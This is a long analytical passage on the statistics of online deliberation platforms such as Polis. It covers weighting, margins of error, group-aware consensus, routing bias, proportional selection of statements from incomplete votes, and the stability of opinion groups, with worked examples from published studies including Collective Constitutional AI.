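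Sana and colleagues conclude that demographic representativeness brings models closer to the public's values, but the evidence is weaker than the consistent order of the results suggests. The Hard and Soft Panels have the same demographic target, yet the gap between them is six times the gap between the Soft Panel and no weighting, so something other than the target must explain most of the Hard Panel's success. It might be chance, since the researchers drew and trained on only one panel and their confidence intervals do not account for the choice of panel.

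Dataset size could also explain the difference, because the models trained on fewer comparisons scored higher. With the same number of updates, they were trained on each comparison more often and changed more. The researchers retrained the two small-dataset models with fewer updates, and the models ranked in the same order. A panel of 145 raters drawn without quotas would have been a better control, but none of the five conditions included one.

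Even the small gain from weighting may not be entirely due to demographics. The Soft Panel also gave each rater equal influence before applying the weights, however many comparisons they had supplied, while the unweighted model seems to have counted every comparison equally. Finally, only 56 of the Hard Panel's 145 members were in the United States. The others matched American demographics on paper but lived in Britain and other countries, and there is no reason to assume that a British graduate has the same values as an American one.

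### When a few people stand for a whole group

One objection to weighting is that it lets a few people speak for a group that never chose them. In the running example, 50 young people account for a fifth of the result, although they may have joined because they differ from others their age. Weighting gives them more influence without widening their range of opinions. Pew Research Center (2023) found that even after weighting, opt-in estimates for adults aged 18 to 29 were off by 11.2 points on average, compared with 2.6 points for those aged 65 and over.

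Leaving the votes unweighted also assumes that absent young people would have voted in a particular way, much like the other participants, most of whom are older. The 50 young people who joined are often a better guide to their age group than the other 950 participants, but there is no way to tell from the votes whether this is true for a given statement. In the example, weighted agreement was 74% and raw agreement 78.5%. If only 30% of all young people agree with the statement, true agreement is 70% and weighting brings the estimate closer. If 80% of them agree and the 50 participants were unusual, true agreement is 80% and weighting makes the estimate worse.

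An organiser can publish both figures, together with the number of people behind each group's weighted share, so that readers can see how much depends on a few participants. Recruiting more people from underrepresented groups is better still. If 100 of the 1,000 participants were young, instead of 50, each young participant would need a weight of only 2, and the effective sample size would rise from about 680 to 900.

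## How many votes a statement needs

Weights change how much each vote counts, but most statements have a more basic problem: they receive few votes. Even if the participants matched the public perfectly and the platform chose at random who saw each statement, a score based on a few dozen votes could be quite inaccurate.

### The error in an agreement rate

If n randomly chosen people vote on a statement and a share p of them agree, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). In the median conversation that Gelauff studied, statements averaged 78.9 votes. At 70% agreement, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 78.9) = 0.10, or 10 points, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 60% and 80%. A quarter of the conversations averaged 51 votes or fewer per statement, which gives a margin of at least 12.5 points. Halving the error takes four times as many votes, so a margin of five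 points requires about 320 votes.

These margins apply when the votes are meant to represent a larger population. An organiser who only wants to know what the participants think can multiply the margin by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where N is the number of participants and n is the number of votes on the statement. With 79 votes from 332 participants, the median number, the margin falls from 10 points to about 9.

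The usual formula fails when there are very few votes. The web page *Polis Deliberation Mirror* presents a conversation from March 2026 about acceptable uses of AI, in which 62 people cast 671 votes on 20 statements and the software found three opinion groups. Each statement therefore received an average of 11 votes per group. The leading statement, which says that schools should teach children to question what AI tells them, had 88% support in the group that liked it least. With 11 votes, the usual formula would put the upper limit for that group's support above 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for small samples, runs from about 59% to 97%. The group probably supports the statement, but there are too few votes to tell whether the support is narrow or nearly unanimous.

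### The error in group-aware consensus

Group-aware consensus (GAC) multiplies the groups' agreement rates, so it combines their errors. For large enough groups, the relative error is approximately:

standard error of GAC / GAC = √(sum over groups of (1 − P) / (P × n))

P is a group's agreement rate and n is the number of votes its members cast on the statement.

Huang and colleagues give no margins of error for the GAC scores of the public's constitution, but their published totals allow a rough estimate. The 275 statements received 38,252 votes, an average of 139 each. If each of the two groups cast half of a statement's votes and 85% of each group agreed, its GAC would be 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72. The relative error would be √(2 × 0.15 / (0.85 × 69.5)) = 0.071, which gives a standard error of 0.051 and a 95% margin of about ±0.10.

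This estimate uses the average number of votes per statement. The true average is below 139 if some of the votes went to statements that the organisers later removed. Polis also does not spread votes evenly, so some statements have fewer votes than the average. A statement with 60 votes would have a margin of ±0.15. Huang and colleagues released the anonymised data, so anyone can replace the average with the actual count for each statement.

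The margin also depends on how the votes divide between the groups. If the second group cast only 20 of the 139 votes, the margin would grow to ±0.14. Even an unlimited number of votes from the larger group would then only reduce it to ±0.13.

When a group is small, one person's vote can decide whether a statement passes. Suppose 101 of 119 votes in the large group are in favour. With Polis's smoothing, that group's rate is 102/121 = 0.843. If 17 of the 20 people in the small group agree, their rate is 18/22 and GAC is 0.69, below the cut-off of 0.723. If 18 agree, GAC is 0.73 and the statement passes.

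The relative error also grows in proportion to the number of equal-sized groups if the total number of votes and the agreement rate stay the same. With 139 votes and 85% agreement, the relative margin is about 14% of GAC for two groups, 21% for three and 35% for five. All of these margins are calculated as if group membership were known, but it is estimated from the same sparse votes.

### Statements near the cut-off

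The margin of ±0.10 is large compared with the differences in GAC between statements in the constitution project. The median GAC was 0.70, only 0.023 below the cut-off of 0.723. The table shows how often a statement would reach the cut-off if 70 random members of each group voted on it.

| True agreement in each group | True GAC | Chance of reaching the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.64 | 3% |
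| 83% | 0.69 | 17% |
| 85% | 0.72 | 37% |
| 87% | 0.76 | 64% |
| 90% | 0.81 | 93% |

The chance at 85% is below one half mainly because smoothing pulls each group's rate slightly towards 50%, which lowers the average score from 0.72 to 0.71.

Sampling error is unlikely to change the outcome for statements far from the threshold. For example, a statement with a GAC of 0.90 has a margin of about ±0.07, so sampling error alone would be very unlikely to remove it from the constitution. For statements with a GAC between roughly 0.62 and 0.82, a different random draw of voters could have changed the outcome, so they need more votes before anyone can say which side of the threshold they belong on.

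Mistakes close to a cut-off arguably do little harm if the aim is a document that most participants would accept. A statement with a true GAC of 0.71 has nearly as much support as one with 0.74, so swapping them barely changes how well the document reflects the participants' views. The mistakes matter more to someone who asks why the constitution contains one principle and omits another, because the reason may be luck.

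Repetition also makes an idea more likely to pass, because each statement of it is another chance. Huang and colleagues list ten public statements that they treated as versions of one theme, objectivity or lack of bias, and then merged. If each version had a true GAC of 0.69 and the errors were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or 84%, compared with 17% for an idea that appeared once. But if all ten versions score highly, their combined votes are much better evidence of support than any single score.

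### Why top-ranked statements are overrated

A statement can reach the top of a ranking because people in general like it or because it happened to be shown to people who like it. Usually both contribute, so the scores of top-ranked statements are too high on average. This effect is often called the winner's curse.

In an extreme case, a conversation might have 128 statements, the median number, with 79 votes on each and exactly 70% of the public agreeing with every one. The top statement would still show about 83% agreement, and the bottom one would be underrated by a similar amount. In a second round of voting, the top statement would, on average, get 70%.

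Statements differ in popularity, so a high score partly reflects real agreement. If true agreement rates average 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points, a statement that scores 90% on 79 votes has an expected true rate of about 86%. With the same score on 20 votes, the expected true rate is only about 80%.

Polis's smoothing makes a much smaller correction. It adds two votes to each statement, one of them in favour, regardless of how people voted on other statements. With 18 agreements out of 20, the smoothed rate is 19/22 = 86%. The calculation above is equivalent to adding 21 votes at the average rate of 70%, which gives (18 + 14.7) / 41 = 80%. An organiser can estimate the right number of votes to add from how much the agreement rate varies between statements in the conversation.

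Weak smoothing also lets statements with few votes rank above statements with many. A statement with eight agreements out of eight gets a smoothed rate of 9/10 = 90%. Another statement, with 267 agreements out of 300, gets 268/302 = 89% and ranks lower. One of the eight agreements may be the author's automatic vote. Ranking by the lower limit of the Wilson interval would reverse the order, since that limit is 68% for the first statement and 85% for the second.

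### Telling two statements apart

If different people vote on each statement, an organiser needs about 1,250 votes per statement for a four-in-five chance of distinguishing true agreement of 70% from 75% at the usual 95% confidence level. This figure is based on the standard error of the difference, √((0.7 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.25)/n), where n is the number of votes on each statement. At least three quarters of Gelauff's conversations had 552 participants or fewer, so they could not have collected that many votes per statement even if everyone had voted on everything.

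Merely putting the two statements in the right order takes fewer votes, as the table shows. It counts a tie as half a success.

| Votes on each statement | Chance of ranking the 75% statement above the 70% one |
|---|---|
| 20 | 64% |
| 79 | 76% |
| 139 | 83% |
| 430 | 95% |

At the median of 79 votes, the order is wrong about a quarter of the time. If fifth place differs from twelfth by a few points, a published ranking is therefore weak evidence that the fifth statement has more support. Grouping statements into broad bands, such as strong support, moderate support and no clear majority, would be more accurate.

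Comparing two statements is easier when the same people vote on both, because someone who tends to agree or disagree then affects both scores in the same way. When votes are sparse, though, few people vote on both. If each of 1,002 participants votes on a random 14% of the statements, only about 20 will have voted on any particular pair.

### How Polis chooses the next statement

All the margins so far assume that the people who voted on a statement are a random sample of those who could have. Polis's routing, the rule for choosing which statement a participant sees next, makes this only partly true. Gelauff reconstructed the rule from the source code:

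priority = [(1 − p) × (1 + E) × a × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

S is the number of votes on the statement so far. The smoothed share of agreements is a = (agreements + 1)/(S + 2), and the smoothed share of passes is p = (passes + 1)/(S + 2). E is the statement's extremity, its distance from the centre of the opinion map. The chance that a participant sees a statement next is the statement's priority divided by the total priority of all statements the participant has not yet voted on.

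Small and colleagues designed the first term to hold back statements that people mostly pass on, the second to help place participants on the map, the third to build consensus and the fourth to give new statements a chance to be noticed. Squaring strengthens all four effects.

The bonus for new statements starts at 9 and falls to 5 after five votes, 3 after ten and 2 after fifteen. A new statement also starts with a neutral agreement rate of 1/2 and a fairly high assumed pass rate of 1/2, which offset part of the bonus. Gelauff calculates that, overall, a new statement has roughly ten times the priority of an evenly divided one with 20 votes.

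The formula strongly favours agreement over disagreement. After ten votes, a statement that everyone agreed with has a = 11/12, while one that everyone disagreed with has a = 1/12. The formula squares this ratio of 11, so the first statement gets 121 times the priority of the second if they have the same extremity. After 30 votes, it gets 961 times the priority. A statement that ten people have all passed on has even lower priority than one they all disagreed with, because passes reduce both a and (1 − p). The statement that everyone agreed with has 14,641 times its priority.

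Few statements are unanimous, so most gaps in priority are smaller. After 30 votes without passes, a statement with 80% agreement has 3.7 times the priority of one with 40%. Extremity can offset this, because statements that divide the participants tend to be further from the centre of the map. With an extremity of 0.92, the 40% statement would have the same priority as an 80% statement at the centre.

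Polis gave all statements equal priority until January 2018, so this formula did not affect the Uber consultation of 2015. A bug made priorities uniform again from March 2025 to July 2026. Collective Constitutional AI took place in 2023, between those two periods, on a modified version of the software. Huang and colleagues say in their announcement that routing may have kept some participants from seeing ideas similar to their own, and they give this as one reason for merging duplicates.

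In Gelauff's data, 29.4% of votes on organisers' opening statements were disagreements, compared with 17.0% on participants' statements. Participants may write more agreeable statements, or routing may give agreeable statements more exposure. Conversations that ran during the bug may help distinguish these explanations. If the gap is just as wide in them, routing is unlikely to be the main cause. Gelauff suggests this comparison but has not yet made it, because someone would first have to establish which conversations the bug affected.

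### Why votes are not missing at random

Missing votes do little harm if the people who did not vote on a statement would have voted like those who did. Polis's routing formula does not use participants' opinions, so everyone who arrives at the same moment has the same chance of seeing a given statement first. This makes it much safer than a social media feed that shows people what they already like, but the scores can still be biased in several ways.

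Early luck affects how often a statement is shown later. After three votes, a statement with three agreements has 16 times the priority of one with three disagreements. A statement that was lucky early gets more votes, which correct its score, while an unlucky one gets fewer and may keep a score that is too low.

In a simplified example, every statement has 70% agreement in the population and first gets ten votes from randomly chosen people. Statements with at least seven agreements then get 90 more random votes, and the rest get none. About 65% of the statements get the extra votes and finish with an average agreement of 71%, while the rest average 54%. The average across all statements is 65%, five percentage points too low, even though every voter answered honestly and the platform chose each voter at random. Polis's routing is less abrupt because low-priority statements can still appear,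 but it biases the average in the same direction. A low score with few votes is therefore weak evidence that a statement is unpopular.

A statement's score also depends on when it is submitted. Small and colleagues note that early participants do not see later statements unless they return, and few do. Suppose 80% of the people who arrive in the first half of a conversation would agree with a statement, but only 60% of those who arrive in the second half. Its true rate is 70%, but if it is submitted halfway through, it will score about 60%. Such differences are likely when an activist network joins first and the general public hears about the process later. Under strict moderation, slow approval causes the same problem for statements submitted earlier.

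How long participants stay adds to this. Those who leave early mostly see high-priority statements, while those who stay also see many of the others. Low-priority statements therefore get a larger share of their votes from the most persistent participants, so comparing a popular statement with an unpopular one also means comparing somewhat different sets of voters.

If organisers knew each participant's chance of seeing each statement, they could correct for some of this by giving more weight to votes from people who were unlikely to see it, much as survey researchers weight groups they have undersampled. But the Polis export does not record those chances, or when moderators approved statements. Gelauff recommends that platforms record them. Uniform random routing would avoid the bias from early luck, but not the bias from arrival times or length of visit.

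### Conversations that people can finish

The simplest way to avoid bias from missing votes is to have few of them, as in the conversations Gelauff calls exhaustible. The table compares these conversations with those he calls open-ended.

| Median | Exhaustible | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 203 | 473 |
| Statements, including those never shown | 85 | 208 |
| Votes in first session | 33.8 | 23.5 |
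| Share of available statements voted on | 93% | 15% |

Multiplying medians gives only a rough guide, but the difference in votes per statement is large. A statement that was open from the start would have about 189 votes in the exhaustible conversation (93% of 203 participants) and 71 in the open-ended one (15% of 473). At 70% agreement, the margins of error are 6.5 and 10.7 points, so the smaller conversation gives more reliable scores. Its margin falls below two points if the score is only meant to measure what the participants think, because almost all of them have voted.

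People also seem to vote more when they can reach the end. Gelauff's text gives a median of 33 votes in a first session for exhaustible conversations and 27 for the others, a smaller gap than the 33.8 and 23.5 in his breakdown by type of conversation. He estimates that people spent 226 seconds in both types. He suggests that participants who have almost finished may keep going, but says that only a controlled trial could confirm this. He classifies conversations by what participants did, not by what organisers intended, so a conversation with unusually committed participants is more likely to count as exhaustible. Commitment could therefore explain both the high completion rate and the extra votes.

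Stricter moderation does not seem to explain the difference. Organisers approved 34% of participants' statements across the exhaustible conversations and 39% across the open-ended ones. Open-ended conversations received an average of about 500 submissions each, compared with 113, so organisers approved about five times as many statements in them. An organiser who wants a conversation that people can finish therefore has to limit the number of approved statements as well as rejecting bad ones.

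If the organiser closes the list early, participants can no longer add ideas that nobody thought of at the start. Collecting such ideas is one of the main reasons to use a wiki survey instead of a poll.

### More statements or more votes on each

With a fixed number of votes, adding statements makes the list more likely to include a good one, but makes that one harder to recognise because each statement gets fewer votes. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022), which tests methods for choosing sets of statements, uses Polis datasets with 20 votes from each voter. One dataset has 162 voters and 31 statements, an average of 105 votes per statement. Another has 1,000 voters and 1,719 statements, an average of fewer than 12.

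The best balance depends on what the organiser wants to find. The table is for an organiser who has 10,000 votes, close to the median of 10,449, and wants to find the single most popular statement. Its figures are based on the assumptions that true agreement rates average 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that the platform spreads the votes evenly across the statements.

| Statements | Votes on each | Top statement's measured agreement | Its true agreement, on average |
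|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 400 | 70% | 69% |
| 100 | 100 | 77% | 72% |
| 200 | 50 | 82% | 71% |
| 400 | 25 | 88% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100% | 65% |

As the number of statements rises from 25 to 400, the winner's true quality hardly changes, but the amount by which its score overstates that quality grows from one point to 18. With 1,000 statements, the winner is worse than with 25. About 100 votes per statement is a reasonable choice under these assumptions. If statements differed less in popularity, each would need more votes, because the differences would be harder to detect.

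People tend to cast slightly more votes each when the list is longer, but at the rate Gelauff estimated, doubling the list would still widen the margins by about a third.

A project that has to include or exclude every statement, like the one for the public's constitution, should divide its votes unevenly. Once a statement is clearly above or below the cut-off, further votes on it are wasted. Polis collects fewer votes on unpopular statements but still collects many on very popular ones whose place is already secure. If the constitution's organisers had first collected 60 votes on each of the 275 statements, they would have had about 21,750 votes left. Using these on the 80 statements closest to the cut-off would have given each about 330 votes in total and reduced the GAC margin from ±0.10 to ±0.065.

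They could also have added a final vote in which everyone judged the same shortlist. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a process for Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders that ends this way. AI and human experts help to produce the shortlist, then all participants rate their agreement with every statement on a five-point scale and rank the statements. The organisers wanted a simple count to make the result more legitimate, but the final vote also solves two of the statistical problems. No votes are missing because of routing, and statements that reached the shortlist partly by luck are judged on new votes.

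If each of the constitution's 1,002 participants had cast another 38 votes, they could all have voted on the 38 statements nearest the cut-off. With two equal groups, the GAC margin for a larger population would have fallen to about ±0.04, and there would have been no sampling error in the estimates of the participants' own views. But few participants return for a second session, and those who do may not be typical. A survey company can invite the same people again and pay them, but an organiser who recruited through an open link may have no way to contact the participants.

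## Choosing a representative set of statements from incomplete votes

Organisers usually make a shortlist by taking the top-ranked statements. Even if every score is accurate, this list can leave nearly half of the participants without any statement they agree with.

### Why popular statements can leave people out

Suppose 100 participants vote on ten statements, and 51 of them agree only with statements A1 to A5, while the other 49 agree only with B1 to B5. Choosing the five statements with the most overall agreement would select A1 to A5, leaving 49 participants with no statement they agree with. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* uses a split like this to criticise ranking by overall agreement. It treats selecting statements as a committee election, in which the statements are candidates, agreement counts as approval, and the list has a fixed number of seats.

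Theorists of such elections use a minimum standard called justified representation. If n people vote and the list has k statements, any group of at least n/k people who all agree with the same statement must include someone who agrees with a statement on the list. With 100 people and five statements, the threshold is 20, so the 49 are entitled to at least one B statement.

A list of four A statements and one B statement would satisfy justified representation. A stricter version, extended justified representation, requires more for larger groups. If 2n/k people all agree with the same two statements, at least one of them must agree with at least two statements on the list, and so on for larger groups. The list would then need at least two B statements to represent the 49.

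Proportional approval voting (PAV) is one way to meet the stricter standard. Each participant adds 1 point to a list's score for the first statement on it that they agree with, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. A list of five A statements has an average score of 0.51 × 2.28 = 1.16 over the 100 participants. A list of three A statements and two B statements has an average score of 0.51 × 1.83 + 0.49 × 1.5 = 1.67, the highest possible.

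Group-aware consensus (GAC) cannot help here, because one camp rejects all ten statements, so they all score close to zero. Polis also reports statements that are typical of each opinion group, but only for the groups its software finds. Justified representation protects any group that is large enough and shares a statement, wherever the software places its members. In an earlier example, the software merged a camp of 40 people among 1,000 into a larger opinion group. With a list of 25 statements, those 40 would be enough to qualify for protection if they shared a statement.

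However, the standard is easy to meet when people agree widely. The public's constitution for Claude covered 95 ideas. If each idea counts as one statement, any 11 of the 1,002 participants who shared a view could have a claim to representation. But the claim fails if even one of them agrees with anything on the list, and nearly everyone probably agrees with at least one statement that has 85% support. A minority can therefore count as represented because a member agrees with a platitude, even if the list omits the one thing the minority specifically wanted.

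### Why a fixed plan can fail

These standards assume that the organiser knows how everyone would vote on every statement. In practice, each participant sees at most t of the m statements. A plan fixed before voting opens determines which statements each participant sees.

To find out how well such plans can do, *Representation with Incomplete Votes* first considers an easier problem, in which the organiser can pick any t statements and learn exactly what share of the whole population agrees with each combination of them. The researchers call this an exact query. A plan that fails with exact answers would also fail with real ones.

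Suppose three statements compete for two places on a list. Half of the population agrees only with statement 1, and the other half agrees only with statements 2 and 3. The list must include statement 1, or half of the population agrees with nothing on it. If each query covers two statements, but never two of these three, the organiser learns only that each has 50% support. The organiser can't tell that the same people support statements 2 and 3 and can only guess which two to list. A random pair omits statement 1 a third of the time.

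The organiser also does not know in advance which three statements matter. 100 statements form 4,950 pairs, so a plan that queries 275 pairs has at most a 3 × 275 / 4,950 = 1/6 chance of including one from the crucial three. Adding the 2/3 chance of a lucky guess gives a success rate of at most 5/6. More decoys like statements 2 and 3 make a lucky guess less likely. For any list of two or more statements, the number of queries a reliable fixed plan needs grows at least as fast as m², so ten times as many statements require about 100 times as many queries.

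Longer lists allow harder cases. One construction for a list of six uses seven statements, each supported by a third of the population, with every pair sharing the same number of supporters. Only queries that include at least three of these statements can reveal the difference, which raises the requirement to m³. A computer search for still harder cases raised it to m¹¹, which is 10²² for 100 statements, before any constant factor.

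The researchers conclude that fixed plans are impractical, but the m¹¹ result concerns very long lists. Their proof requires a list of at least 72 statements, and at that length it shows only that a plan with too few queries fails about one time in 73. The formula in the proof brings the success rate down to one half only when the list has about 7,300 statements. For a list of five statements, the proven requirement is m².

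That requirement is manageable for a conversation of ordinary size. If 1,000 people each vote on a random 20 of 100 statements, about 38 people vote on any given pair, enough to expose the trap with three statements. Judging a whole list is harder. The expected number of people who have voted on every statement in a given five-statement list is only 0.2, so the organiser can rarely observe directly how many participants agree with none of them.

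### Using earlier votes to choose later questions

An adaptive plan avoids this difficulty by showing a provisional list to everyone. The algorithm in *Representation with Incomplete Votes* starts with any k statements. It asks participants about these together with batches of other statements until it has covered all m, and calculates how much each statement outside the list would add to the PAV score. It then adds the statement that would raise the score most, removes the one whose removal lowers it least, and repeats. It stops when no statement outside the list would add as much as 1/k, which guarantees that the list satisfies extended justified representation.

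With exact queries, the work grows with m·k²·log k. For 100 statements, a list of five and 20 statements per query, the full calculation is short:

- Each query has room for 20 − 5 = 15 outsiders, so covering all 95 takes seven queries.
- Each swap raises the PAV score by at least 1/k² = 0.04.
- The score cannot exceed 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 = 2.28, so there are at most about 57 swaps.

The limit is therefore 7 × 2.283 / 0.04, or about 400 exact queries.

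No organiser can make an exact query, though. Each participant supplies only their own votes, so the algorithm needs many people to estimate how the population would vote. In this example, the proof requires estimating each change in the PAV score to within 1/300. An ordinary poll on an evenly split question would need about 86,000 respondents for a margin that narrow, and here tens of thousands of estimates must all be accurate at once.

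For a 95% chance of success, the published formula requires about 2.9 million participants per query, and more than two billion in total. If the organiser protected only groups of 40% of participants, instead of 20%, each query would still need about 59,000 people. When each query is one real voter, the requirement grows with m·k⁶·log k·log m, so the length of the list (k) affects it far more than the number of statements (m).

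The researchers also designed a version that wastes fewer votes on statements that clearly have little support. It keeps votes from earlier rounds, shows promising statements to more people, and makes each swap as soon as the evidence for it is strong enough. Its proven worst-case guarantee is slightly weaker.

### Covering as many participants as possible

In *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots*, Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues (2026) pursue a simpler goal, choosing statements so that as many participants as possible agree with at least one. Achieving this coverage with the chosen statements doesn't show that every viewpoint is present among the participants.

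Suppose 60 of 100 people agree with statement X, 55 of those 60 also agree with Y, and 30 of the other 40 agree with Z. The two most popular statements, X and Y, cover 60 people, while X and Z cover 90. A greedy algorithm finds the better pair by starting with the most popular statement and repeatedly adding the one that covers the most people not yet covered. It always reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage, and under a standard assumption in computer science, no fast algorithm can guarantee more.

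In this study, a query is one person's vote on one statement, so its query counts are not comparable with those above. Lindeboom and colleagues prove that fixed plans need at least about m² votes to get close to the 63% guarantee. Adaptive plans need at least about m votes, because if only one statement has any support, an algorithm must try nearly all of them to find it. Their adaptive greedy algorithm needs about m·log m votes.

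The constant factors are again large. For 1,000 statements, a list of eight and 20 statements per participant, the paper gives the requirement as 432,920 votes. Its formula gives 4,329,280, so the published figure seems to be too small by a factor of ten. Asking every participant about every statement takes 1,000 votes per person, so by the formula the adaptive plan saves votes only with more than about 4,300 participants, rather than the 432 implied by the published figure.

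### Tests on real conversations

Real opinions are rarely as hard to represent as the cases in the proofs. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* tested its algorithms on 13 Polis datasets, choosing lists of five, seven and ten statements from 20 votes per participant. The algorithm that needs fewer votes passed a sufficient test for extended justified representation in 83% of cases, with between 87 and 1,000 participants rather than the billions assumed in its proof. Choosing the most popular statements failed the test in 38% of cases, even with every vote available. A list that fails may still satisfy extended justified representation, because the test is stricter than the standard itself.

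The same study combined votes from two Reddit forums, one left-leaning and one conservative, and chose ten comments from 2,135. About a quarter of the 608 voters approved of at most one of the ten most popular comments. With ten comments chosen by PAV using complete information, that share fell to less than a tenth. The algorithm that works from incomplete votes produced a similar distribution of approved comments across voters, although each voter saw fewer than 1% of the comments.

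Lindeboom and colleagues tested their algorithms on 18 Polis datasets, choosing eight statements from each. With complete votes, the algorithms covered about 80% of participants on average. When each participant answered about one set of 20 statements, coverage was 85% to 95% of the level achieved with complete votes. With five sets per participant, the second algorithm reached about 95% of that level. The theoretical guarantee for that algorithm would have required each participant in the Uber consultation to answer about 711 million sets.

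With complete votes, the better of the two algorithms covered, on average, 6.3% more participants than choosing the most popular statements did. That gain is modest, but the average may hide conversations in which the most popular statements leave out a large group.

In both studies, the researchers had to fill in the missing votes before they could simulate an adaptive plan, because they could no longer ask the original participants. Software that fills gaps by looking for patterns may make people seem more predictable than they are, which would make the algorithms look better. The researchers also changed the mix of opinion. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* removed every statement with more than 60% approval, because near-universal agreement makes the standard trivial to meet. Removing those statements leaves a sensible test of how to represent disagreement, but the same rule would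 have discarded most of the statements in the public's constitution.

### Comparing selection rules

*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compares several rules on data from Remesh, a commercial platform where participants write an opinion and vote on a few written by others. The data cover six questions about protest, each with 105 to 307 American participants and about as many opinions. A model predicted the missing votes, and the researchers counted any predicted chance of approval above 50% as agreement.

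They measured the share of people who agreed with none of the opinions on the list. On the two questions they classed as controversial, rules that enforce justified representation usually left the fewest people out when the list had two or three opinions. Choosing the most popular opinions did no better than choosing at random, and sometimes did worse. A bridging rule, which ranks each opinion by its approval in the political group that likes it least, did better than choosing by popularity but usually worse than the representation rules. It also found the opinions with the broadest cross-party support, as it was designed to.

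No rule was best on every measure. On somewhat longer lists, a rule that spread its choices across the range of opinions sometimes left fewer people out than the representation rules did. The researchers recommend their own rule, which balances the number of people each opinion represents and is designed to avoid near-duplicates. But their results on duplication are hard to interpret because, under the stated threshold, two opinions count as near-duplicates unless more than 80% of participants vote differently on them.

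To check whether the findings depended on the predicted votes, Hafid and colleagues repeated the analysis on complete votes from about 200 people in the United Kingdom. They had discussed nine policy questions in small groups and voted on one another's opinions. For lists of two or more statements, the representation rules again left fewer people out than choosing by popularity did.

Choosing statements by popularity did best on lists of one. This result was mathematically certain, because the most approved statement always leaves the fewest people without one they approve of, though the researchers call it unexpected.

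The UK data are a weak check on the American results. They consist of 174 groups, each with five people and five opinions, and the researchers acknowledge that summarising five opinions doesn't require an algorithm. The researchers also had no data on political leanings, so they could not test the bridging rule. A stronger check would be to take large conversations in which people voted on nearly every statement, like those Gelauff calls exhaustible, then hide most of the votes, predict them and see whether the same rules still perform best.

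All these measures treat agreement with a listed statement as representation. Venkat's 2024 randomised trial instead measured whether people felt represented. According to Gelauff, it used a nationally representative sample to compare Polis's summary with summaries from two other algorithms, one based on the theory of collective choice and one on formal models of argument. Participants felt better represented by the collective-choice method than by Polis. This evidence is valuable because it comes from people's reactions instead of simulated votes, but Gelauff describes the trial in one sentence and does not give the size of the difference, which an organiser would need to know before changing methods.

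### The influence of early voters

Adaptive plans have a political disadvantage because the first participants' votes help decide which statements later participants see. Under a fixed plan, nobody's votes affect which statements others see. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* itself gives this as a reason an organiser might prefer a fixed plan.

The proofs for adaptive plans assume that every participant is a random draw from the population, so that early voters differ from later ones only by chance. That assumption is doubtful when anyone with a link can join. Suppose 30% of the population agrees with a statement, but the first 100 people to see it come from an activist network in which only 5% do. The Wilson interval for its support would reach only 11%, well below the 20% threshold for a list of five. An algorithm filling that list would therefore show the statement less often, although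 its supporters in the population are numerous enough to claim a place.

Polis already has a version of this problem, because its routing favours statements that earlier participants agreed with. An organiser who rejects adaptive selection for this reason should also object to the usual routing. An algorithm based on PAV instead favours statements that would add most for people who agree with few of the statements on the provisional list.

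An organiser can limit the influence of early voters by inviting participants in random order, if a survey company or a lottery supplies them. This brings the process closer to the assumption in the proofs. The organiser can also reserve some of each person's questions for random statements. With 1,000 participants and 100 statements, five random questions each would give every statement about 50 votes that do not depend on what earlier voters thought. Statements that arrive late also need some reserved questions. The guarantees cover only statements that enough people have had a chance to vote on, so the researchers suggest a deadline for submissions.

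Finally, the organiser can test the list on new participants, whatever method was used to choose it. A list of five meets justified representation if, for every other statement, fewer than 20% of people agree with that statement and with nothing on the list. With 100 statements, the organiser could divide the other 95 among seven random groups of 200 people, with each person voting on the five listed statements and up to 15 others. This would take at most 28,000 votes, fewer than the constitution project collected. At the 20% threshold, each estimate would have a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, so the organiser could detect any large group that the list had clearly left out, but would need more votes to settle borderline cases.

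## When opinion groups are stable

Group-aware consensus (GAC) depends on the opinion groups that Polis reports, while justified representation does not. If Polis assigns participants to different groups, every statement's GAC score can change even though nobody has changed a vote. The number of groups also matters because organisers, journalists and researchers often present it as a finding about the public, as Gelauff notes.

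### Five kinds of stability

Opinion groups are stable if they stay much the same when the organiser changes something that should not matter. They can be stable under one such change but not another.

| What changes | How to test it | What different groups would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The software's random starting point | Run the same votes again from another start | The algorithm has several answers of similar quality |
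| The participants | Draw a new sample and regroup | The groups depend on who happened to join |
| The votes | Hide some of each person's votes and regroup | The groups depend on which statements people happened to see |
| The values in empty cells | Fill the cells by another method | The groups come partly from guesses |
| The number of groups | Ask for three groups instead of two | The number is partly the analyst's choice |

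The first test is the easiest to pass because software that always starts from the same point produces identical groups every time, even if they are meaningless.

### Comparing two groupings

Group labels are arbitrary, so the people in Group A on one run may be in Group B on the next. The Rand index avoids this problem because it is based on pairs of people. Two groupings agree on a pair if both put the two people together or both separate them, and the index is the share of pairs on which they agree.

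Suppose the software divides 100 people into two groups of 50, and on a second run ten people from each group swap places. Although 80 people stay with their group, the two groupings agree on only 67.7% of pairs. Two unrelated divisions into halves would agree on about 50%. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this:

adjusted index = (R − E) / (1 − E)

The adjusted Rand index is (R − E) / (1 − E), where R is the Rand index and E is its expected value if group membership were random. Here it is (0.677 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.35. Identical groupings score 1, and groupings that agree no more than chance score about 0.

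An organiser can imitate a fresh sample without recruiting anyone, using a method called the bootstrap. The organiser draws names at random from the original list of participants, putting each one back, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some people appear more than once and about 37% do not appear at all. The software then groups the new sample, and the organiser repeats the procedure perhaps a hundred times. The bootstrap shows how much the groups depend on chance in who joined, but not how they would have differed if a different kind of person had joined.

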